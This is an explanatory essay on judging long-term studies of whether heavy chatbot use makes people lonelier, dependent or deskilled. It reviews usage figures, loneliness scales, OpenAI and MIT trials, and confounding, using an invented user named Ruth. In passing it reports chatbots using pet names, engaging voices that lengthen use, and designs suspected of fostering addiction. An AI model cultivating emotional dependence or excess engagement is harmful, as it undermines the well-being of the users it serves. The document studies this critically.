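# Does heavy chatbot use leave people lonelier, more dependent and less skilled? How to judge the long-term studies

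## The claim that heavy chatbot use harms people over time

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for many different tasks. Others are companion products, such as Replika, which people use mainly for company. Since 2024, researchers have used trials, repeated surveys and usage records to study whether heavy users become lonelier, emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or less able to work without it.

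An invented case illustrates the worry. Ruth, who writes reports for a housing charity, asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph, explain a letter from her pension fund, suggest a dinner, and occasionally tell her whether a friend's message sounded annoyed. Her requests are reasonable and the answers are decent. A year later, she sees her friends about once a month instead of weekly, and when the chatbot is down for a day, she writes a report that her manager sends back. Someone who read all her conversations from that year could not identify one that did the damage, and the chatbot may not have done any.

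The claim is that heavy chatbot use causes outcomes like Ruth's. Heavy use means use far above the average of the group studied. Every study sets a different threshold, so the number of minutes or messages matters more than the label. Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having less social connection than one wants. It differs from being alone, so Ruth's monthly dinners count as a sign of loneliness only if she minds them. Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without AI. It can be low because the person has lost the skill (deskilling) or because they never learned it. Ruth could once write a good report, so hers would be a case of skill loss, whereas a student who has let a chatbot write every essay since the first term never learned the skill. Researchers measure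 use and its outcomes with questionnaires, tests and usage logs, and evidence about one outcome is only weak evidence about the others.

The question also bears on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in their interest. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) claim that over-reliance on chatbots leads to deskilling and addiction, and that alignment researchers have overlooked both. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them about deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists publish elsewhere, so the count measures only one community's attention and can't show whether the harm is real. One reason they give for the neglect is that a violent or illegal answer is visible in a single reply,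 while these harms may only show up over a whole dialogue or across many, which is why Ruth's assistant would pass any check that grades its replies one at a time.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays Business Insider's account of an OpenAI briefing on 2 December 2026. Google puts its Gemini app at a billion users a month, and Meta reported over a billion a month for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these monthly figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one. A person who opens an app once a month is counted in a monthly total but usually not in a weekly one. Many people must also be counted in several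 of these totals. A harm that reached only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users would still affect about 1.2 million people.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what people do with the chatbot. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They took one message from each and had a language model sort the messages by topic, so that no researcher read them. By the middle of 2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and looking for information made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, about 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and 4.2% were about computer programming. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%.

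That 1.9% is a share of messages, not of people. If a hundred users send a thousand messages and 19 of them are personal, one user may have sent all 19, or 19 users may have sent one each. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Relationships and personal reflection took up 3.2% of the conversations they collected, yet only about a fifth of the participants reported that they had never used AI for social purposes. "Social purposes" is broader and vaguer than the category OpenAI's classifier used, but the two figures suggest that many people occasionally use chatbots for personal matters.

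The 1.9% figure may be too low, even for its period. The classifier's instructions put "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role play, and an apology to one's boss under writing. When Chatterji and colleagues had people label a set of public conversations, the classifier assigned the broader category of self-expression less often than the people did. The sample also excludes users who gave their age as under 18 and conversations that users had deleted, which may well have been more private. It covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how people use Replika. Even so, 1.9% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages sent each day in June 2025 is about 50 million messages a day.

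Even with a generous correction, most chatbot use consists of errands like Ruth's. If heavy use of a general assistant makes people lonelier, the harm comes from either the small share of personal use or the errands themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe how errands could do it. The assistant may replace a person the user would have asked for help, or it may take over a task that would have brought the user into contact with others. They also describe how errands could have the opposite effect, if the assistant speeds up the work and the user spends the saved time with friends. The usage figures don't show which effect is stronger.

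### Four explanations for the same link

At least four different histories would produce a correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, and each could be Ruth's.

Heavy chatbot use may cause people to become lonelier, more dependent or less skilled. For example, Ruth used to take her questions to the colleague at the next desk, and half of those conversations led to lunch plans. Now she asks a chatbot and gets better answers, but the lunches have stopped. She also hands over part of her writing to the chatbot, so she no longer practises that part.

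The outcome may instead cause the use, which researchers call reverse causation. Ruth's closest friend moved abroad in February. Ruth was lonely by March, and in April she began talking to the chatbot in the evenings because nobody else was around. A survey in May would show that she was lonely and used the chatbot heavily, but concluding that the chatbot had made her lonely would reverse the order of events. Studies of skill face the same problem, because a weak writer may turn to a chatbot because she finds writing hard.

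A third factor may cause both heavy chatbot use and loneliness. When Ruth was promoted, she had twice as many reports to write and worked much later. She used a chatbot more because of the reports and spent fewer evenings with friends because of the hours, but neither change affected the other. She would be just as lonely without the chatbot.

Finally, everyone may have been changing anyway. Ruth is thirty-three and her friends are having children. People her age who have never used a chatbot also see their friends less than they did last year. Studies that follow users over time are especially vulnerable to this problem, because use tends to rise by itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that recent sign-ups send 50% more messages a day six months after opening an account than they did at the start. (OpenAI does not explain how it counts people who quit. If they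 drop out of the average, some of the rise is due to keener users being the ones who stay.) Anything else that rises over the same six months, such as loneliness over a winter, will seem to rise with chatbot use.

The explanations can both be true. Loneliness could lead Ruth to use the chatbot, and the chatbot could then keep her at home. A study that found only one of these effects would be correct but incomplete. The two are hard to separate because people choose how much to use a chatbot (self-selection), so heavy and light users already differ before use has any effect.

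### Random assignment, comparison groups and standard deviations

With random assignment, users don't decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Researchers recruit, say, 600 people and toss a coin for each one. Those who get heads use a chatbot daily for a month, and those who get tails do not. People whose friends have moved away, people with new promotions, and people with traits that nobody thought to ask about end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Neither loneliness nor a promotion can affect the coin toss, so random assignment rules out reverse causation and the third factor. Some imbalance remains by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would usually produce, and that gap shrinks as the groups grow.

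The people who got tails are the comparison group, and they deal with the remaining explanation, that everyone was changing anyway. Say that the chatbot group's average loneliness score rises from 40 to 43 over the month. On its own that looks like three points of harm. If the comparison group went from 40 to 42 over the same weeks, two of the three points belong to the season, or to the experience of filling in questionnaires, and the estimated effect is

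(43 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 1 point.

What the one point means also depends on what the comparison group does with its time. The same chatbot could look harmful beside a group that texts a human stranger every day and harmless beside a group that writes a diary. The choice of comparison can also reduce bias from participants' guesses and from uneven dropout. When Zhao and colleagues asked regular users to give up AI for two weeks, they had the comparison group give it up for one day. Because both groups had to give something up, participants were less likely to guess the hoped-for answer and supply it, and dropouts were less likely to come almost entirely from one group.

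A one-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. One loneliness questionnaire runs from 20 to 80 and another from 1 to 4, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out a group's scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD is 10 points, a one-point effect is 0.1 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, a change she might not notice. An effect of 0.5 SD would move her to about the 69th. These effects are averages, so 0.1 SD could mean that everyone shifted by 0.1 SD, or that one person in twenty shifted by two SDs, a very large change, while everyone else stayed the same.

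Researchers can randomly assign people's chatbot habits for a few weeks, but hardly for five years, and a trial that gives a chatbot to newcomers can only study effects on new adopters, as Zhao and colleagues note. Surveys and usage logs can cover people who have used a chatbot for hours a day since 2023, but those people chose to use it that much rather than being randomly assigned to.

### Four meanings of accumulation

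The phrase "over time" is ambiguous. People who say that the harm of chatbot use accumulates may mean any of four things, and a study can confirm one of them without testing the others.

They may mean that more use per day does more harm, so three hours a day is worse for Ruth than twenty minutes. This claim is about dose, and it could be true even if the harm wore off overnight, as tiredness does.

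People who make this claim may mean that the same daily use does more harm the longer it lasts. Ruth uses a chatbot for twenty minutes a day throughout, but this harms her more in the second year than in the first month, perhaps because her colleagues have by then stopped expecting her questions. To test this, researchers have to record how long people have been using chatbots separately from their minutes per day. Zhao and colleagues did so by asking participants how long they spent with AI each day and how long they had held a ChatGPT account. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, since daily use grows with the age of the account. Long-standing users also differ from newer ones. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after ChatGPT's release, against 48% by June 2025. A comparison of old accounts with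 new ones is therefore partly a comparison of men with women, unless the researchers adjust for gender.

A different claim is that harm remains after use stops. Suppose Ruth gives up the chatbot in January, and in March she still reports doing worse than before she started using it. Researchers can test this claim only by measuring people again some time after they quit. This matters to users because harm that disappears within a week of stopping is easy to undo.

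In the last meaning, the one in Ruth's story, many sessions that would each look harmless in any test add up to a harmful total. Suppose each session lowers her unaided writing by 0.001 SD. By the standard formula for planning a trial, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one session. If none of the effect faded between sessions, the total after 500 would be 0.5 SD, and 63 people in each group would be enough to detect it. But if Ruth recovered fully overnight, 500 sessions would leave her no worse off than one.

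## Measuring use, loneliness and dependence

To find out whether Ruth has become lonelier, researchers need her loneliness scores from January and December. They usually get both from a questionnaire, and two sound questionnaires can give different results for the same year.

### Loneliness scales

Psychologists most often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a set of 20 questions. Participants in ARIC, a long-running American heart study, fill in a form titled *UCLA Loneliness Scale*, reporting how often they feel "left out" or "close to people", from never to always. Each answer is worth 1 to 4 points, so totals run from 20 to 80.

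The ULS-8, a short form, has eight statements. Under UCLA's scoring rules, people rate each one never (1), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or often (4). Six statements describe loneliness, such as "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me". The other two, "I am an outgoing person" and "I can find companionship when I want it", describe the opposite, so researchers reverse their points, giving 4 for "never" and 1 for "often". The score is the average of the eight answers. For example, Ruth might sometimes lack companionship and sometimes feel left out (3 points each), and never be unhappy about being withdrawn (1). She is sometimes outgoing and can often find companionship, which earn 2 points and 1 point after reversal. If she answers "rarely" to the remaining three statements (2 each), she has 16 points and a score of 2.0.

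Now suppose a trial finds that a month of chatbot use raised loneliness on this scale by 0.10 SD, in a group whose SD is 0.77 points. In points, the effect is

0.10 × 0.77 = 0.077,

or about 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 4. Ruth's own score can't move by 0.08, because changing one of eight answers by one step moves the average by 1/8, or 0.125. The group average would rise by 0.08 if about 62 people in every hundred each changed one answer by one step, say from "rarely" to "sometimes" feeling left out, and everyone else answered as before. It would also rise by 0.08 if one person in 39 went from the lowest possible score to the highest. An effect of 0.5 SD would be about three one-step changes per person.

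The ULS-8 measures circumstances and temperament as well as feelings. A contented woman who never thinks of herself as outgoing scores 1.375 even if she gives the least lonely answer to every other item, while an equally contented extrovert scores 1.0. That gap is almost half an SD, and it comes from temperament rather than distress. It hardly matters when researchers compare the same person's scores a year apart, because temperament changes slowly. But it could mislead them when they compare heavy users with light users, if shy people use chatbots more.

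None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely", so someone who would rather not call herself lonely may still admit that she often feels left out. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) in Britain calls this approach indirect, and recommends asking three UCLA questions alongside a direct one, "How often do you feel lonely?" The reason for asking both ways, according to the Campaign to End Loneliness, a British charity, is that researchers have tested the UCLA questions for validity and reliability, while the direct question lets people judge for themselves whether they are lonely.

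The choice of measure has affected a finding about chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question, but did not predict a significant fall on a broader measure of social connection. The question was about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the previous four months, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

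Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures a stable part of how people see themselves, and she would not expect chatbot use to reshape someone's whole self-image. This is plausible, since after a bad autumn Ruth might well report feeling more isolated but would probably describe her place among her friends much as she did last year. Chance is another possible explanation. A score based on a single answer is noisy, since one gloomy afternoon can move it by a full step. If each of two independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

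### Social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers measure contact with other people separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of ChatGPT's ordinary users and a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The trial used the ULS-8 loneliness scale and three other questionnaires.

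They measured contact with the Lubben Social Network Scale, designed for older people. It has six questions, three about relatives and three about friends, each worth 0 to 5 points. People count how many friends they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. Ruth used to see her friends weekly and now sees them monthly. Her answers to all six questions could be unchanged, so the scale could miss the main change in her social life.

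The team measured emotional dependence with the Affective Dependence Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. The scale was designed for human relationships and covers intense longing for a partner, subordination to that partner, loss of autonomy, self-deception and negative feelings. Some of this applies easily to a chatbot, but it isn't obvious what subordination to ChatGPT would look like. A low score could mean that a user isn't dependent, or that the questions don't fit the kind of dependence she has.

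The last questionnaire, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, also runs from 1 to 5. It covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, and use of the chatbot to change one's mood. A high score is not a clinical diagnosis. Someone who works with a chatbot for six hours a day will probably think about it a lot, so hours of use and scores on this scale are likely to correlate somewhat even if the hours do no harm.

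Both of these scales are hard to use at the start of a trial, because people can't sensibly report withdrawal from something they have barely used. Phang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any dependence that developed in the first few days became part of the baseline.

### Self-reports, minutes and messages

The amount of use is no easier to measure. The simplest way is to ask, as Folk and Dunn did when they had participants report how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. According to Hedrih, this included regular social conversation and companionship as well as advice on life decisions, and 26% to 30% of participants reported some such use in any given survey. A self-report can cover every chatbot a person uses, which no company's records can do. But few people can accurately recall four months of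 small exchanges, and mood can distort their answers about both loneliness and use. If Ruth fills in the survey on a bad evening, she may overestimate both her isolation and the time she spends with the chatbot, and the two will look linked even if neither has changed.

People may also misdescribe what they talk about. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon therefore used language models to identify the topics in users' chat histories, then compared the intensity and depth of the chats with users' ratings of their own well-being.

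Usage logs don't rely on people's memory, but they record messages, which researchers have to convert into time. Phang and colleagues could add up the length of the audio clips for spoken conversations, but text has no clips, so they used the same rule for both. They counted the gap between messages as time spent if it was under a minute, and counted 15 seconds if it was longer. Someone who sends a message every 50 seconds for a quarter of an hour is counted as using the chatbot the whole time, while someone who pastes in a draft and reads the suggestions for ten minutes before replying is counted as using it for about a minute at most. When the team checked the rule against real audio, its estimates broadly tracked the actual length of conversations but tended to be too low. The shortfall is probably worse for text, because the rule misses time spent composing long messages.

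Counting messages would be simpler, but Phang and colleagues measured minutes in the trial because people speak and type differently. Someone typing may put five questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time and so looks like a much heavier user. But for their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT users, they defined heavy use by the number of voice messages sent in a day. That is defensible when everyone in the comparison is speaking, but it means "heavy use" refers to minutes in one half of the paper and to messages in the other.

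Counts of minutes or messages measure how much people use a chatbot. To distinguish an hour of work on spreadsheet formulas from an hour of talking about a divorce, researchers also need to know what people said.

### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues ran OpenAI's platform study in late 2024 to find this out at scale without anyone reading the conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users and ChatGPT speak to each other, because they expected speech to draw out more emotional use than text. They studied a random sample of the mode's users and a second group of heavy users, made up of everyone who was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. Once someone qualified for the second group, the team followed all of that person's later voice conversations. They analysed more than 3 million conversations across the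 two groups.

To sort them, they wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each of which asks a language model one question about a conversation, to be answered yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 are narrower. Twelve concern the user's messages, for example whether the user is seeking emotional support or prefers the chatbot to people. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it uses a pet name like "honey", and two concern an exchange between the user and the chatbot. The model is told to ignore fiction that a user wants help writing, and may answer no when a message is too short to judge.

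The program starts with the broad questions. If the model's answer is no to every broad question linked to a narrow one, the program skips the narrow one and records a no. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content, though the team still ran about 36 million classifications. One wrong no to a broad question can also cause the program to record a no for several narrow questions where the correct answer is yes.

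They checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations inside OpenAI, but they give no error rates. They describe the results as useful for general patterns, not as a precise account of any one conversation. They also compared the classifiers' results with survey answers from around 400 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the team analysed. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as the narrower ones for affection, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

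Long conversations create a further problem. When the model judges messages one at a time and a single yes marks the whole conversation, length alone produces false alarms. Suppose the model wrongly answers yes for 1% of messages. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% in a conversation of 5 messages, and

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% in a conversation of 100.

Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues tested a correction on the data from their trial, where the model did judge individual messages. Instead of scoring a conversation 1 for any yes, they scored it by the chance that a random draw of K messages would include at least one yes. If a conversation has N messages and m of them are marked yes, the score is

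1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one yes in 100 messages and a draw of five, the score falls from 1 to 0.05. The heaviest users' scores came down somewhat, but the overall pattern held. For the platform study the model judged each whole conversation in one go, so the arithmetic doesn't apply directly, though a long conversation still gives it more chances to find something.

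Heavy ChatGPT users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Heavy users differed even more from one another. Among the about 6,000 who spoke mostly English, most triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Emotional content appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Researchers would therefore learn very little about this small minority from an average over all heavy users, let alone over everyone with an account.

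The survey results were milder. In November 2024, 4,076 people answered 11 questions in a pop-up window, 1,743 of them heavy users and 2,333 from the random sample. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect distress if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend or preferred it to face-to-face conversation. People chose whether to respond, and the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website. Voice mode had started out on phones only, so many of the most devoted voice users may never have seen the survey. The question about being upset at losing access is also hard to interpret, because someone could agree with it because they would miss the company or because they need ChatGPT for work.

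The team also followed heavy users for three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the daily share of conversations marked yes and fitted a straight line to those shares. They included people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the group. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few people's rose clearly. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

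The mostly flat or falling lines are less reassuring than they seem. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If their heaviest days were also their most emotional ones, we would expect a decline afterwards even if nothing had changed in their lives. The researchers also missed whatever happened before that day, which for a long-standing user may include when the habit formed. And they tracked the emotional content of conversations, which can stay constant while a person grows lonelier. The survey went out only once, so it can't show whether people's loneliness changed.

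### Whether to call it addiction

Some users describe their habit in stronger terms than any of these scales use. Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 discussion boards, and presented the results in 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that many of the writers said a chatbot dominated their thoughts at the expense of other activities, and others had tried to quit and failed. Both are standard criteria for behavioural addiction, which involves an activity such as gambling rather than a drug. The team attributes the habit to chatbots working like a genie, giving people exactly what they want, instantly and with almost no effort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that the design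 of chatbots could be partly to blame.

The posts came from people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were. These posts are good evidence of what the problem feels like and which chatbot features people find hard to resist. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers sought out people who already had it. No one examined the writers, so the posts also can't show whether someone who spends all night in role play is losing sleep because of the chatbot or using it because she is depressed and can't sleep.

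Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025), by contrast, question the idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or struggling to function in daily life. A distinct addiction would have to be more than loneliness, depression or a general habit of spending too long online that happens to involve a chatbot.

Symptom lists can't settle the disagreement, because they also fit many things people love. A woman who sings in a choir may think about it all week, feel low when rehearsals stop for the summer, and sing to cheer herself up. She would score high on preoccupation, withdrawal and mood modification, but she wouldn't need treatment. She differs from an addict because the choir doesn't damage the rest of her life. The critics want better evidence that chatbot use does this kind of damage. The posts in Shen's sample do describe it, but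 they are self-reports, and the sample was chosen for distress.

The critics have the better case on the diagnosis, but they object only that the evidence is insufficient, and a habit with no agreed name can still do a person a lot of harm. A stronger test would start with people who score high on a scale of problematic use. Clinicians would interview them without knowing their scores, look for harm to work, sleep or relationships, and see them again months later to check whether the compulsion persists when their mood improves.

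## Comparing heavy users with light users

One way to find out whether heavy use harms people is to compare heavy users of a chatbot with light users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Seven of its eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, and it covers the same four-week trial that OpenAI's team reported alongside its study of voice users. The trial was randomised, but the finding that heavier users ended up worse off did not come from comparing the randomised groups.

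### A trial of voice and topic

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use ChatGPT by typing, by talking to a neutral voice, or by talking to a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters, or whatever they liked. Combining these assignments produced nine groups, with an average of 109 people each.

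The researchers asked everyone to chat for five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes, with individual averages from about 1 minute to just under 28. Over four weeks, the typical participant spent about two and a half hours with the chatbot, and the heaviest user about 13 hours. At twenty minutes a day, Ruth would have been one of the heaviest users in the trial. "Heavy use" here means roughly ten or fifteen minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for three hours every night.

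The four outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The team first measured dependence after a week of chatting, so a heavy user whose dependence jumped in that week and then stayed level would show no change.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) finished. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people leave for reasons connected with both their mood and their assigned chatbot. For example, lonely people assigned a text chatbot might quit out of boredom, while equally lonely people assigned the engaging voice stayed. The voice group would then be lonelier on average at the end, even though the voice had made nobody lonelier.

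The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT helped them. People may be more likely to sign up for such a study during a bad spell, and many bad spells pass within a month. Later trials included people who used no chatbot, which makes it possible to separate the chatbot's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway.

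This trial randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke, and what they talked about, but they chose for themselves whether to stop after five minutes or continue for fifteen. Comparing the engaging voice with text is therefore an experiment, but comparing fifteen-minute users with five-minute users amounts to a survey, and self-selection can distort it as much as any other survey.

### Two versions with different findings

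In the 25 March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice and topic both affected people, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. Voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, although this advantage shrank among heavier users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

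Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later revised *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* and changed its main finding. In the new abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, even though both the chatbot and the users behaved differently from one condition to another. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

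Copies of the second version of the trial paper sometimes open as the first, so it is worth checking the text before citing it. The second version has "Extended" in its title and no longer has "Randomized" in its subtitle. If the abstract describes benefits of voice, it is from the first version, released in March.

The March version already contained some evidence for the later conclusion. In it, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the conditions when they followed people's scores across the weeks. They did find such effects when they predicted each person's final score from their starting score, condition and minutes of use.

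The results of that second analysis list 981 observations but 4,896 "residual degrees of freedom". This figure should equal the number of observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates, so it can't be larger than 981. Five times 981 is 4,905, which is nine more than 4,896, and nine is a plausible number of quantities to estimate. I think the data file held five rows per person and the software treated each row as a different person.

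If so, the standard errors, which measure how far chance could move each estimate, were too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An effect that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero, and so unlikely to be due to chance, would really be only 1.1 from zero. Chance alone produces a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The slopes for minutes of use would also be less certain, because they came from the same analysis.

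The number of comparisons also made false alarms likely. Two contrasts for voice and two for topic, each tested on four outcomes, make 16 comparisons. If these were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 56%. The outcomes overlap, so the true probability is somewhat different, but a few small effects among 16 comparisons are weak evidence that voice or topic matters.

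### How a bad month can look like harm from a chatbot

The link between minutes of use and worse outcomes remained after the revision. The simplest explanation that doesn't involve harm is that lonely people used the chatbot more and were still lonely at the end. Fang and colleagues largely accounted for this by adjusting for starting loneliness, which in effect compares people who began with the same score. The adjustment mattered a lot because someone who started one point lonelier than another participant finished about 0.88 points lonelier on average.

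It can't account for anything that happens after the first questionnaire. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on anybody, but one participant in five has a bad month during the trial, perhaps because a relationship ends or a parent falls ill. The bad month adds 5 minutes to that person's daily use and 0.2 points to their final loneliness on the scale from 1 to 4. The researchers don't ask about it. Daily use also varies for reasons unrelated to loneliness, and this other variation has an SD of 3 minutes.

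The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two quantities (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of minutes (the square of their SD). Having a bad month is a yes-or-no matter with a probability of 0.2, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Then

covariance = 5 × 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.16

variance of minutes = 5² × 0.16 + 3² = 4 + 9 = 13

slope = 0.16 / 13 ≈ 0.012 points per minute.

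Someone who chats for fifteen minutes a day would finish about 0.12 points lonelier than someone who chats for five, even though the chatbot had no effect on either of them. Adjusting for starting loneliness would not change this difference, because bad months are equally common among people who started out lonely and people who started out content. Analysing the change in each person's loneliness instead of the final score would not help either, because the bad month caused that change.

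Comparing heavy users with everyone else is just as misleading. Suppose people having a bad month chat for an average of 9 minutes a day and the others for 4, which gives an overall average of 5, close to the trial's. If minutes follow a bell curve within each group, about 9% of participants chat for more than ten minutes a day, and four-fifths of these heavy users are having a bad month. The heavy users finish 0.13 points lonelier than the rest.

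A larger trial would make researchers more confident in the wrong slope without removing the error. With 981 people, the slope would already be more than three standard errors from zero if about 0.4 points of spread in final loneliness remained after the adjustment. Finding the same pattern for all four outcomes wouldn't rule out the bad month either, because a person whose relationship has just ended may be lonelier, see fewer people, and feel more need of the chatbot.

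These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme. On the eight-question loneliness scale, a person's score would change by more than 0.2 points if two answers each moved one step in the same direction. Before comparing the example with the published results, readers need to match the units, because Fang and colleagues reported slopes per SD of daily use rather than per minute. In the example, one SD is √13, or about 3.6 minutes, so the slope becomes 0.044 points per SD. Someone who compared a published slope of 0.04 with the example's per-minute slope of 0.012 would conclude that the bad month could explain less than a third of the published slope, when it could explain all of it.

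Self-selection can also hide harm. People who feel worse after talking to a chatbot may cut back, so the remaining heavy users are mostly people who enjoy it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start also leaves some bias, because questionnaires measure it imprecisely. Two women may both score 2.0 on the first day, one because she is moderately lonely and the other because she is very lonely but had a good afternoon. The second is more likely both to use the chatbot heavily and to score higher at the end. Heavy use may still be causing harm, but we would expect to see the same link if use were harmless and unhappy people used the chatbot more, so the link does little to help us choose between the two explanations.

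The revised abstract also links higher trust in the chatbot and greater social attraction to it with more emotional dependence and problematic use. Social attraction is roughly the feeling that someone would make a good friend. These links could help identify people at risk, but a person who finds ChatGPT good company will probably also agree with some statements about needing it, so the questionnaires may partly be measuring the same feeling.

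### Why adjusting for minutes can mislead

The bad month also shows what could have gone wrong with the March findings about voice. Comparing voice with text among people who used them for equally long can mislead, because the condition changed how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while engaging-voice users averaged 6.16.

Suppose two participants each chat for six minutes a day, one by text and one with the engaging voice. That is well above average for the text group and slightly below average for the voice group. Something probably prompted the text user to chat for so long, perhaps a bad month, whereas six minutes is normal for a voice user. If the researchers matched people on minutes, they would be comparing text users with voice users who are less likely to be having a bad month. The adjustment would undo the similarity that random assignment had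 created between the groups.

In the invented example, neither the voice nor the minutes affect loneliness, so the true difference between the groups is zero. A regression that adjusts for minutes would nevertheless estimate the effect of the engaging voice as

0 − 0.0123 × 1.81 ≈ −0.022 points.

The engaging voice would seem to reduce loneliness slightly. Fang and colleagues reported a benefit in the same direction in March, but that doesn't prove that their result arose this way.

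Adjusting for minutes of use is a problem even without bad months. If the engaging voice harmed people by getting them to talk for longer, the extra minutes would be part of its effect. Holding minutes constant would remove that part, like testing whether a bigger plate makes people gain weight by comparing only those who ate the same amount. To learn what happens when a company gives its chatbot a more engaging voice, researchers should compare everyone assigned to that voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

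### Whether the group with the most minutes did worse

The random assignment does allow a limited test of whether spending more time with a chatbot is harmful. People assigned to the engaging voice spent 42% longer with the chatbot than people assigned to text, and this difference came from the assignment rather than from problems in their lives. If the extra time were harmful, the engaging-voice group should have done worse, other things being equal. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups.

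That result counts against the idea that a couple of extra minutes a day does great harm, but the test is too weak to rule out a small harm. Split evenly, the 981 people make three groups of 327. If we again assume 0.4 points of leftover spread, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness only if the difference was at least about 0.09 points. Dividing that by the 1.81 extra minutes gives about 0.05 points per minute, four times the slope in the bad-month example. If each extra minute did 0.012 points of harm, the expected difference between the groups would be 0.022 points, and researchers would need about 5,000 people in each group for the same chance of detecting it.

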